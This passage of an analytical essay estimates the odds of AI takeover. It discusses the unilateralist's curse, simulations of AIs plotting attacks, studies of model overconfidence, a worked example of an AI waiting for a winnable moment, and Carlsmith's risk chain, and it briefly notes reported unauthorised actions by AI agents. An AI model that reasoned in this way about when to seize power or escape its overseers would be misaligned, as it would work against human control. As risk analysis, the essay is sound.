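The same arithmetic applies to twenty AIs that each estimate their chance of success once, at a single moment. If the true chance is 10% and their errors are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one of them estimates 40% or higher. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several agents decides for all of them because any one can act alone.

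This remedy is harder to apply when there are many AIs, because every one of them has to adjust its own estimates. If nineteen out of twenty do, the other may still overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover. Some people therefore expect that before any AI can take over the world, one will wrongly believe it can, and will try so that a rival with different goals doesn't do so first. They see little reason to think that an AI's judgement about takeover will improve as fast as its other abilities.

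titotal built several small simulations of this. In the first, a thousand AIs are plotting, and each needs ten years of preparation to reach an 80% chance of victory. They do not know this figure and have to guess it. Their guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack usually comes after about 3.8 years, because the AI with the lowest guess attacks first. With ten plotters, it usually comes at around 7.5 years. Even with three, all of them would have to guess ten years or more for the first attack not to be early, which happens only one time in eight.

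Another version releases the AIs one after another over five years. The later ones are more capable, need only one year of preparation instead of ten, and estimate more accurately how much they need. But these later AIs were released too late to attack first. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that was 7.6 years too optimistic.

titotal also found a version in which the good planners do go first. If the earliest AIs need 100 years of preparation and their guesses are off by only about ten, they are still preparing when much better AIs appear and attack on time. When titotal cut the 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

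The simulations probably exaggerate the effect by assuming that the AIs make independent errors. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same error, so the number of independent guesses is closer to the number of distinct models. If half the variance in the guesses came from an error shared by all thousand AIs, the first attack would come after 5.4 years on average, compared with 3.5 if the errors were independent.

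An AI that attacks too early may also still succeed. The simulations track how long the AIs prepare, but do not give the chance of success for an AI that attacks after seven years when it needed ten. titotal considers AIs so cautious that they wait until they estimate a 99.999% chance of success, and would probably win even if they had misjudged somewhat. He accepts that some AIs could be this cautious but doubts that all would be, particularly since weaker AIs can expect to be replaced, and his argument requires only one exception.

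### Would an AI that could win misjudge its odds?

The usual reply is that an AI clever enough to take over the world could also tell whether it would succeed. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts no warning shots from a superintelligence, partly on the grounds that such an AI would not make clumsy mistakes.

The conclusion is right for a very strong AI because even a rough guess at its odds gives the correct answer. Suppose an AI would win 99% of the time and its estimates have the same errors as before. It would put its chances below 40% only if its estimate were five standard deviations too low, which practically never happens.

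A very weak AI is fairly safe from this kind of error too. If its true chance is 1%, only about one in 70,000 of its estimates will reach the 40% threshold. Mistakes are most common among AIs whose chances are a little below the threshold. If the true chance is 30%, one estimate in three will be high enough to act on. So the first failed attempt could come from an AI that was quite close to winning, unless weaker AIs make much larger errors, which they may well do. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead of 1, about one in 55 estimates by the AI with a 1% chance will reach the threshold.

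The two sides disagree less about this than it seems. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a much less capable AI could cause a disaster, and titotal accepts that his argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. The book is about the attempt that succeeds, while titotal is writing about the first attempt of any kind. They can both be right if there is a long enough period in which AIs are capable enough to attempt a takeover but not to succeed.

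titotal and *If Anyone Builds It* disagree about what a failed attempt would lead to. titotal expects that after several attacks people would demand drastic restrictions, perhaps including a treaty to ban AI development. *If Anyone Builds It* is much less hopeful, because AI companies could say that a disaster caused by a weaker AI shows the need for smarter ones. It compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which continued after COVID even though scientists were still arguing about whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic.

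The unconditional odds of takeover depend partly on how people respond to a failed attempt. Later attempts are less likely to succeed if people close half of the openings, but not if they explain the failure away. titotal's argument is more convincing for a series of attacks than for a single one, though an AI that watched the first attempt fail would also learn from it.

Another argument for good judgement is that training favours it. An AI that trades shares on bad forecasts loses money, and its developer will fix or replace it. But this works best for forecasts with quick results, and Davidson pointed out that political plans rarely give those.

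### How well models predict their own success

Researchers have tested how well current language models estimate their chances of success before they start a task. Most of the tasks involve programming, so the results provide little direct evidence of how well a model would judge its chances of taking over. They do show whether models that are good at something can also judge their own ability accurately.

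*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software problems that take many steps to solve. Before any attempt, a separate agent built on the same model could read the code but not run or change it, and then estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models for an estimate based only on the description of a task, such as configuring a server by typing commands. It used one set of 100 tasks and a harder set of 89. Of the three models it tested, GLM-5.2 is large and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer's own device.

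| Model | Tasks | Actual success rate | Overestimate before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software problems | 35% | 35 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software problems | 22% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software problems | 27% | 37 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line, easier set | 73% | 13 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line, harder set | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line, easier set | 55% | 22 points |
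| Tmax-9B | Command-line, harder set | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line, easier set | 42% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line, harder set | 22% | 41 points |

Every model was overconfident. On the harder set, the models in *Blind Spots* lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 tries, and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

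For an agent choosing its moment, telling good chances from bad ones matters even more. Researchers measure this ability by how often a model gave a higher chance of success to a task it solved than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates made before starting the tasks scored 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish between tasks. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide.

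In the hundred-moment example, a signal that is right 64% of the time would score 0.64 on this measure. A calibrated agent with that signal would never act, because it would need a signal that is right at least 73% of the time. An agent with the same signal that overestimated its chances by 35 points would put them at 55% at a typical moment, when they are really 20%. It would act most of the time and usually lose.

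An outside observer can correct for some of this. Kaddour and colleagues could remove almost all of the average error in GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work by rescaling the model's estimates to fit the actual results. But those estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures, so the rescaled ones would have to stay close to the model's overall success rate of 35%. Anyone who knew that rate would lose little by ignoring the model's estimate for a particular task.

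Asking several models may not help much either. In the same study, three models predicted before each attempt whether it would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. If AIs from different companies share this optimism, the unilateralist's curse is weaker than it would be if their errors were independent. But the typical AI is then too optimistic, and there may be no cautious majority.

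### Whether models act on what they predict

A model might state a high chance of success without acting on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models work contracts. A model saw nine programming tasks in a row, and for each one it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve.

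If success would gain as much as failure would lose, an agent that simply maximises expected profit makes an attempt when it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. Nearly all of the models' decisions fitted a similar rule, accepting when the stated chance of success was above some level. That level tended to be higher than 50% because the models were somewhat risk-averse. Their choices were reasonable given their beliefs about their chances, which were too optimistic.

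Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had mostly become more cautious, and was no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit, even though its instructions were to learn from its failures.

In these trials the researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would. They allowed reasoning in a separate experiment on 499 longer software tasks, where the model gave a new estimate after every step. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than the others', and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually grew less confident during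 a task, but by about the same amount whether the attempt was succeeding or failing. The models in both studies were unreliable at noticing that an attempt was going wrong, which is when a plotter would most need to stop.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour. It limits the share of attempts that would succeed. But overconfidence also leads to more attempts, which can make the overall odds of a successful takeover higher than with an agent that correctly decides not to try, as in the 20-moment example.

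### Self-knowledge can improve

These weaknesses may not last. In their simplest test, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell from one Claude model to the next, though they found no such trend in the GPT or Llama models. Models may also be able to predict their own success better than their stated confidence suggests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-report across 12 models and 38 tasks, and found that ratings of effort and ability predicted success better than confidence did.

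Developers can also train for calibration directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent at every step according to

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the agent's stated chance of success, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30%, the agent earns the most on average by saying 30%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The agent, a small model that carried out household tasks in a text-based game, trained for 120 rounds of 24 attempts each. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 points to less than 12.

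Hathidara found that the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A coup plotter with the same skills would know which countries to avoid but would be poor at picking the day. The agent also needed 2,880 attempts with known results to learn this much, and nobody can practise a takeover that often. An AI could practise on simulations, but it would have to judge how closely they resembled a real takeover.

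None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in October 2026, so a better-calibrated model may already exist. The tested models' past success rate on similar tasks is a safer guide to whether they will succeed than their own forecasts. There is no past success rate for AI takeover, so an observer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the record of coups, the AI's abilities and the state of the defences.

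### Do present systems wait for good odds?

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on unauthorised actions that AI agents had taken outside these experiments. Some of the actions failed, and people noticed others. None was an attempt to take over, so they shouldn't be counted in a takeover success rate. But they suggest that at least some current systems act before they are nearly certain of getting away with it.

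The agents may not have misjudged their chances. If getting caught didn't matter to them, they would have acted on almost any chance of success. The known cases also leave out unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, so the agents would look careless even if most such actions went unnoticed.

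## Choose the rate that fits the question, and combine the steps

A government setting a ten-year budget for preventing AI takeover needs the unconditional odds, because it has to allow for the chance that no AI ever tries. If its military AI stopped obeying orders an hour ago, it no longer has to allow for that chance and needs the success rate given an attempt. The last column of the table comes from an example worked through below. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

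| Question | What to use | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a takeover in the next ten years? | Unconditional odds | 17% |
| An attempt has begun. How likely is it to succeed? | Success rate given an attempt | 67% |
| Will the AI make an attempt? | Its own estimate at each moment, compared with its attempt threshold | 26% chance that it will |
| Could seizing power ever be worthwhile for it? | Its own estimate at the best moment it can recognise | 67%, against a threshold of 60% |
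| How would it do if it had to act at an arbitrary time? | Random-moment rate | 2% |

The average moment is a poor guide to whether seizing power could ever be worthwhile, because an AI can let average moments pass. An AI that needs a 60% chance and has a 2% chance at a random moment looks harmless. But if it can recognise the rare moment that offers 67%, it only has to wait for one. (An AI that isn't calibrated may also see such moments where there are none, because of the optimizer's curse.)

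Even a good opportunity for takeover has to offer the AI more than it could get by other means. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical model that has some interest in a takeover because it would like more paperclips. It can make a dozen now, or behave well in training for a small chance of joining a takeover later, and the later gains are unlikely to be worth giving up the dozen. Similarly, many people would benefit from a billion dollars, but most never try to get it.

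The random-moment rate is useful when somebody other than the AI picks the date. Suppose overseers discover that an AI is planning a takeover and decide to cut off its access next Tuesday. If the AI has to fight that day or not at all, its chance of success is the random-moment rate of 2%, or less if the overseers have prepared. If they had waited for it to move first, its chance would have been 67%.

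### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose an AI gets one moment a year for ten years when it could attempt a takeover. Each moment has a 2% chance of being winnable, independently of the others. The AI's signal is right 99% of the time, the AI's threshold for acting is 60%, and it can make at most one attempt. Nobody replaces it during the ten years.

1. As in the earlier takeover example with a 99% signal, the AI gets a "go" at 2.96% of moments, and 67% of those are winnable. That is above the threshold, so the AI acts on the first "go" it gets.
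2. The chance of at least one "go" in ten moments is 1 − 0.9704^10, or 26%.
3. The unconditional odds are 26% × 67%, or 17%.

An AI with perfect information would do only slightly better. It would win whenever at least one of the ten moments was winnable, which happens 18% of the time. The AI with the 99% signal wins less often because it misses a few winnable moments and sometimes uses its one attempt on an unwinnable one.

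The increase from 2% to 17% requires both the signal and the ten moments. The AI would still win only 2% of the time if it had the signal but only one moment, or if it had ten moments but no signal and had to guess when to make its one attempt.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time gives very uneven results.

| Change to the example | Chance of an attempt | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds |
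|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 67% | 17% |
| Threshold of 70% | 0% | none to measure | 0% |
| Threshold of 5% | 26% | 67% | 17% |
| Signal right 98% of the time | 0% | none to measure | 0% |
| Signal always right | 18% | 100% | 18% |
| 1% of moments winnable | 0% | none to measure | 0% |
| 4% of moments winnable | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 20 moments | 45% | 67% | 30% |
| Openings last, so all ten moments are alike | 3% | 67% | 2% |

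The last row assumes the AI's reading stays the same too. New readings each year would make the AI more certain whether the weakness existed, but couldn't raise its odds above 2%.

The three zeros in the last column are there because the AI in the example is only just willing to act. After a "go" signal, its chance of success is 67%, and it needs 60% to act. It never acts if the share of winnable moments is below about 1.5%, the signal is right less than about 98.7% of the time, or the threshold is above 67%. Lowering the threshold to 5% changes nothing.

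An observer can't look up an AI's threshold, so neither the 17% nor the zero is a reasonable final answer. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to a similar problem, an employer worried about a disloyal employee. The employer estimates what the employee might want and how likely he thinks he is to succeed or get caught, using ranges instead of single numbers because she is unsure. A computer draws 1,000 possible employees from those ranges and finds the best choice for each. If a small attack turns out to be best for 300 of them, she puts the chance of a small attack at 30%.

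Someone with no idea of the AI's threshold could likewise treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The AI would then act on a "go" for 67% of those values, and the unconditional odds would be 67% of 17%, or about 12%.

Uncertainty about the openings lowers the figure a little more. If we know the threshold is 60% but think it equally likely that openings come and go or that they last, the odds are halfway between 17% and 2%, or about 10%. The threshold can lower the estimate the most, since it can reduce the odds to zero. But once we average over what we don't know, the number of separate openings matters slightly more. Defenders can also investigate and change that number. Improving the AI's signal from 99% to perfect adds only about one percentage point to the odds.

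These comparisons depend on the ranges chosen. Someone sure that no AI would act on less than a 90% chance of success would care much more about the signal.

### Does the AI want control at all?

The 17% is for an AI that would take control if its chances were good enough. To get the odds for an AI whose aims we don't know, we multiply by the probability that it is that kind of AI. The unconditional odds are 1.7% if that probability is 10%, and about 9% if it is 50%.

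This probability may matter more than any other input, because the answer is proportional to it and estimates of it vary so widely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* builds on a theorem that, for almost all goals in a broad class, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. The theorem doesn't imply a probability close to 1, because developers don't pick goals at random from that class and an AI can avoid shutdown without controlling human affairs. The preprint also finds that an AI has no reason for confrontation if its goals penalise harming or disobeying people heavily enough.

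Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think people should at least take seriously the argument that misaligned AI would seek a takeover, but that the argument ultimately needs extensive empirical evidence. People often infer that because most goals would benefit from power, an AI with a misaligned goal would actively try to get it. *Scheming AIs* argues that this doesn't follow, especially while the AI is still weak compared with humans. So there is no agreed number for how likely a misaligned AI is to seek a takeover.

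Whatever rate we choose, we have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. An AI with modest goals might rarely find a takeover worthwhile. We can allow for this by giving it a high threshold for acting or by lowering the chance that it wants control. If we do both, our estimate of the odds of takeover will be too low.

Multiplying can also give the wrong answer when the inputs are related. Suppose half of all developers are careful. Their AIs never want control, and only 1% of the moments they face are winnable. The other half are careless. Their AIs want control 20% of the time, and 4% of the moments are winnable. An AI that wanted control would win 0% of the time at a careful developer and 32% at a careless one. On average, 10% of AIs want control and the success rate is 16%, which multiply to 1.6%. But the only AIs that want control are at careless developers, so the true figure is half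 of 20% of 32%, or 3.2%. The multiplication works only if the success rate is the one for AIs that want control, which here is 32%.

### Where a coup rate could enter Carlsmith's chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities to reach his original estimate of about 5% by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise | Probability |
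|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power than to build attractive AI that does | 40% |
| 4 | Some AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
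| 5 | This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tries low and high values for each premise, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%.

Premise 5 is the obvious place for a coup rate because it is about whether power-seeking succeeds. Replacing his 40% with the 50% success rate that coup researchers report would raise the total to 6.4%. To account for plotters choosing their moment, someone might instead use the estimated success rate for coups at random moments, 15% to 40%, which gives a total between 1.9% and 5.1%.

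That correction would be a mistake. Premise 5 assumes, from premise 4, that AIs are already seeking power on a large scale. These AIs have chosen their moment, since any that preferred a better one would still be waiting. The success rate therefore has to be the one for moments that AIs choose. Using the random-moment rate would wrongly remove the effect of that choice.

The uncorrected rate of one half doesn't fit either. Coup lists include attempts that collapse within hours, whereas premise 4 requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Attempts that get that far should succeed more often than attempts in general. Premise 5 also covers all the power-seeking combined. If five AIs each made one independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded.

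Other differences lower the rate. Humanity has to lose power permanently, which is much harder to bring about than holding power for a week. And premise 4 could be true because AIs had stolen money or taken over some infrastructure, even if none had tried to take over the world. Carlsmith settles on 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from complete disempowerment, but a world that had suffered such damage would be in serious trouble. That figure is a judgement, and the coup record isn't a good reason to replace it.

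The coup literature is more useful for seeing how premises 4 and 5 are connected. An AI that refuses poor odds makes fewer attempts, which lowers premise 4, and wins more of those it makes, which raises premise 5. If AIs turned out to be much pickier than Carlsmith expected, so that premise 4 fell from 65% to 40% and premise 5 rose from 40% to 65%, the total would still be 5%. Someone who raises premise 5 because AIs will wait for good odds also has to lower premise 4.

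In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The 20% is the chance that misaligned AIs in use will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. It covers both whether they try and whether they succeed, so a coup success rate has no place in this version. Replacing the 20% with a half would assume that an attempt is certain, and would raise the total from about 5% to about 11%.

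### Reference classes that already include everything

Besides using a chain of premises, we can estimate the risk from past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AI resembles, called reference classes, and asks how often those events ended badly. The averages below are his weighted arithmetic means for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

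| Reference class | What he measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Earlier technologies | Chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

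He puts most of the weight on species and known threats, which he finds the most informative. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes.

These figures are all unconditional odds, meaning they don't assume an attempt, so they shouldn't be multiplied by a success rate. The species figure, for example, counts all the species that could have died out, including those the newcomer left alone. If coups were added as another class, the comparable number would be the 2% of country-years with a successful coup, rather than the half of coup attempts that succeed.

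Choice of moment hardly matters in the species class, because early humans did not wait until other animals were vulnerable. But the choice of species introduces a selection effect, since people use humans as the example because humans came to dominate. Freitas-Groff tries to allow for this by averaging over related genera (groups of closely related species). About 67% of the genera of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. He assumes that the other great apes caused no extinctions, so the average over the four genera of great apes is 17%. Averaged over all 72 genera of primates, it is 0.9%. The same extinction record therefore gives answers that differ 72-fold, depending on whether humans are counted alone or with all other primates.

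His figures for takeover need even more care. He puts AI control over the resources now available to humans at between 5% and 60%, but this is mostly a share of resources, not a probability of takeover. One of his comparisons is with governments and corporations, which control about 20% of resources on his weighted average, but that doesn't mean they had a 20% chance of taking over the world. If an AI controlled a fifth of the economy and humans could still take it back, that would not count as a takeover in the sense used for the worked example.

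Freitas-Groff offers his numbers as a starting point, and they can reasonably be used as a rough check on an estimate built up in steps. Very different estimates of takeover would pass this check, because the top of his extinction range is more than 1,600 times the bottom and extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover.

### Common errors

Someone who has just learned about selection can easily correct for it twice. In the worked example, the AI makes an attempt 26% of the time. Multiplying this by the random-moment success rate of 2% gives takeover odds of 0.5%, but the right answer is 17%. The 26% counts only moments with a "go", so the success rate must also be for those moments.

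The coup researchers' success rate of one half already includes whatever human plotters gained by choosing their moments. People can therefore make the same mistake in the other direction if they raise that rate because an AI would choose its moment too. Only an AI's advantage over human plotters justifies raising it.

A different error is to apply an average rate to an agent that can decline to act. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise analysts who estimate terrorism risk with methods designed for engineered systems. Unlike a worn valve, terrorists can study their options and choose when to act.

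Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at one data centre and a 10% chance at another. The defender knows these odds but not which centre is the weak one. If she assumes that the attacker picks at random, she will put his chance of success at 50%. But if he knows which centre is weak, his chance is 90%. And if he would attack only with at least a 60% chance of success, her 50% estimate would lead her to expect no attack.

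Brown and Cox go further and argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge when estimating the probability of an attack may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know things that the analysts don't. That seems too strong for this case. A defender who realises that the attacker knows which centre is weak can work out the 90% without knowing which one it is. Their warning is more convincing when the defender doesn't know what sort of thing the attacker might know, for instance because she has never considered that either centre might be weak. Defenders facing an AI that understands their systems better than they do could often be in that position.

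Treating the success rate of attempts as the total risk gives estimates that are too high. The AI in the worked example wins 67% of its attempts, but its chance of taking over within ten years is 17%, or 1.7% if there is only a 10% chance that it wants control. Even if a superintelligence would almost certainly win if it tried, the total risk also depends on how likely it is that such an AI exists, wants control and makes an attempt.

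Ten years without an attempt would also be only weak evidence that the odds are low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI wants control and behaves like the one in the example, and a 50% chance that it doesn't want control at all. If it wants control, there is still a 74% chance that it will make no attempt in ten years. So ten years without an attempt would lower the probability that it wants control only from 50% to 43%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 73 years without an attempt.

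No invention has caused human extinction, but that is also weak evidence that technology is safe. Freitas-Groff calculates that such a clean record would be less than 1% likely only if threatening inventions had, on average, more than about a 31% chance each of causing extinction. And if an invention had caused extinction, no one would be alive to observe it.

Carlsmith argues that as AIs get better at planning, they also get better at predicting which attempts people would detect and stop. We might therefore see fewer failed attempts and conclude that developers had fixed the problem, when the AIs had only become more careful. He thinks the period in which AIs openly seek power and fail could be short, or might never happen.

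An absence of attempts can also mean that deterrence is working, or that the AI has no interest in power. We can't tell which from the record alone, and the difference matters if conditions change. Suppose the AI in the example needs a 70% chance of success before it acts. It never makes an attempt while 2% of moments are winnable. If defences weaken and that share rises to 4%, a "go" gives it an 80% chance of success, and its odds of taking over in the next ten years rise from zero to 32%.
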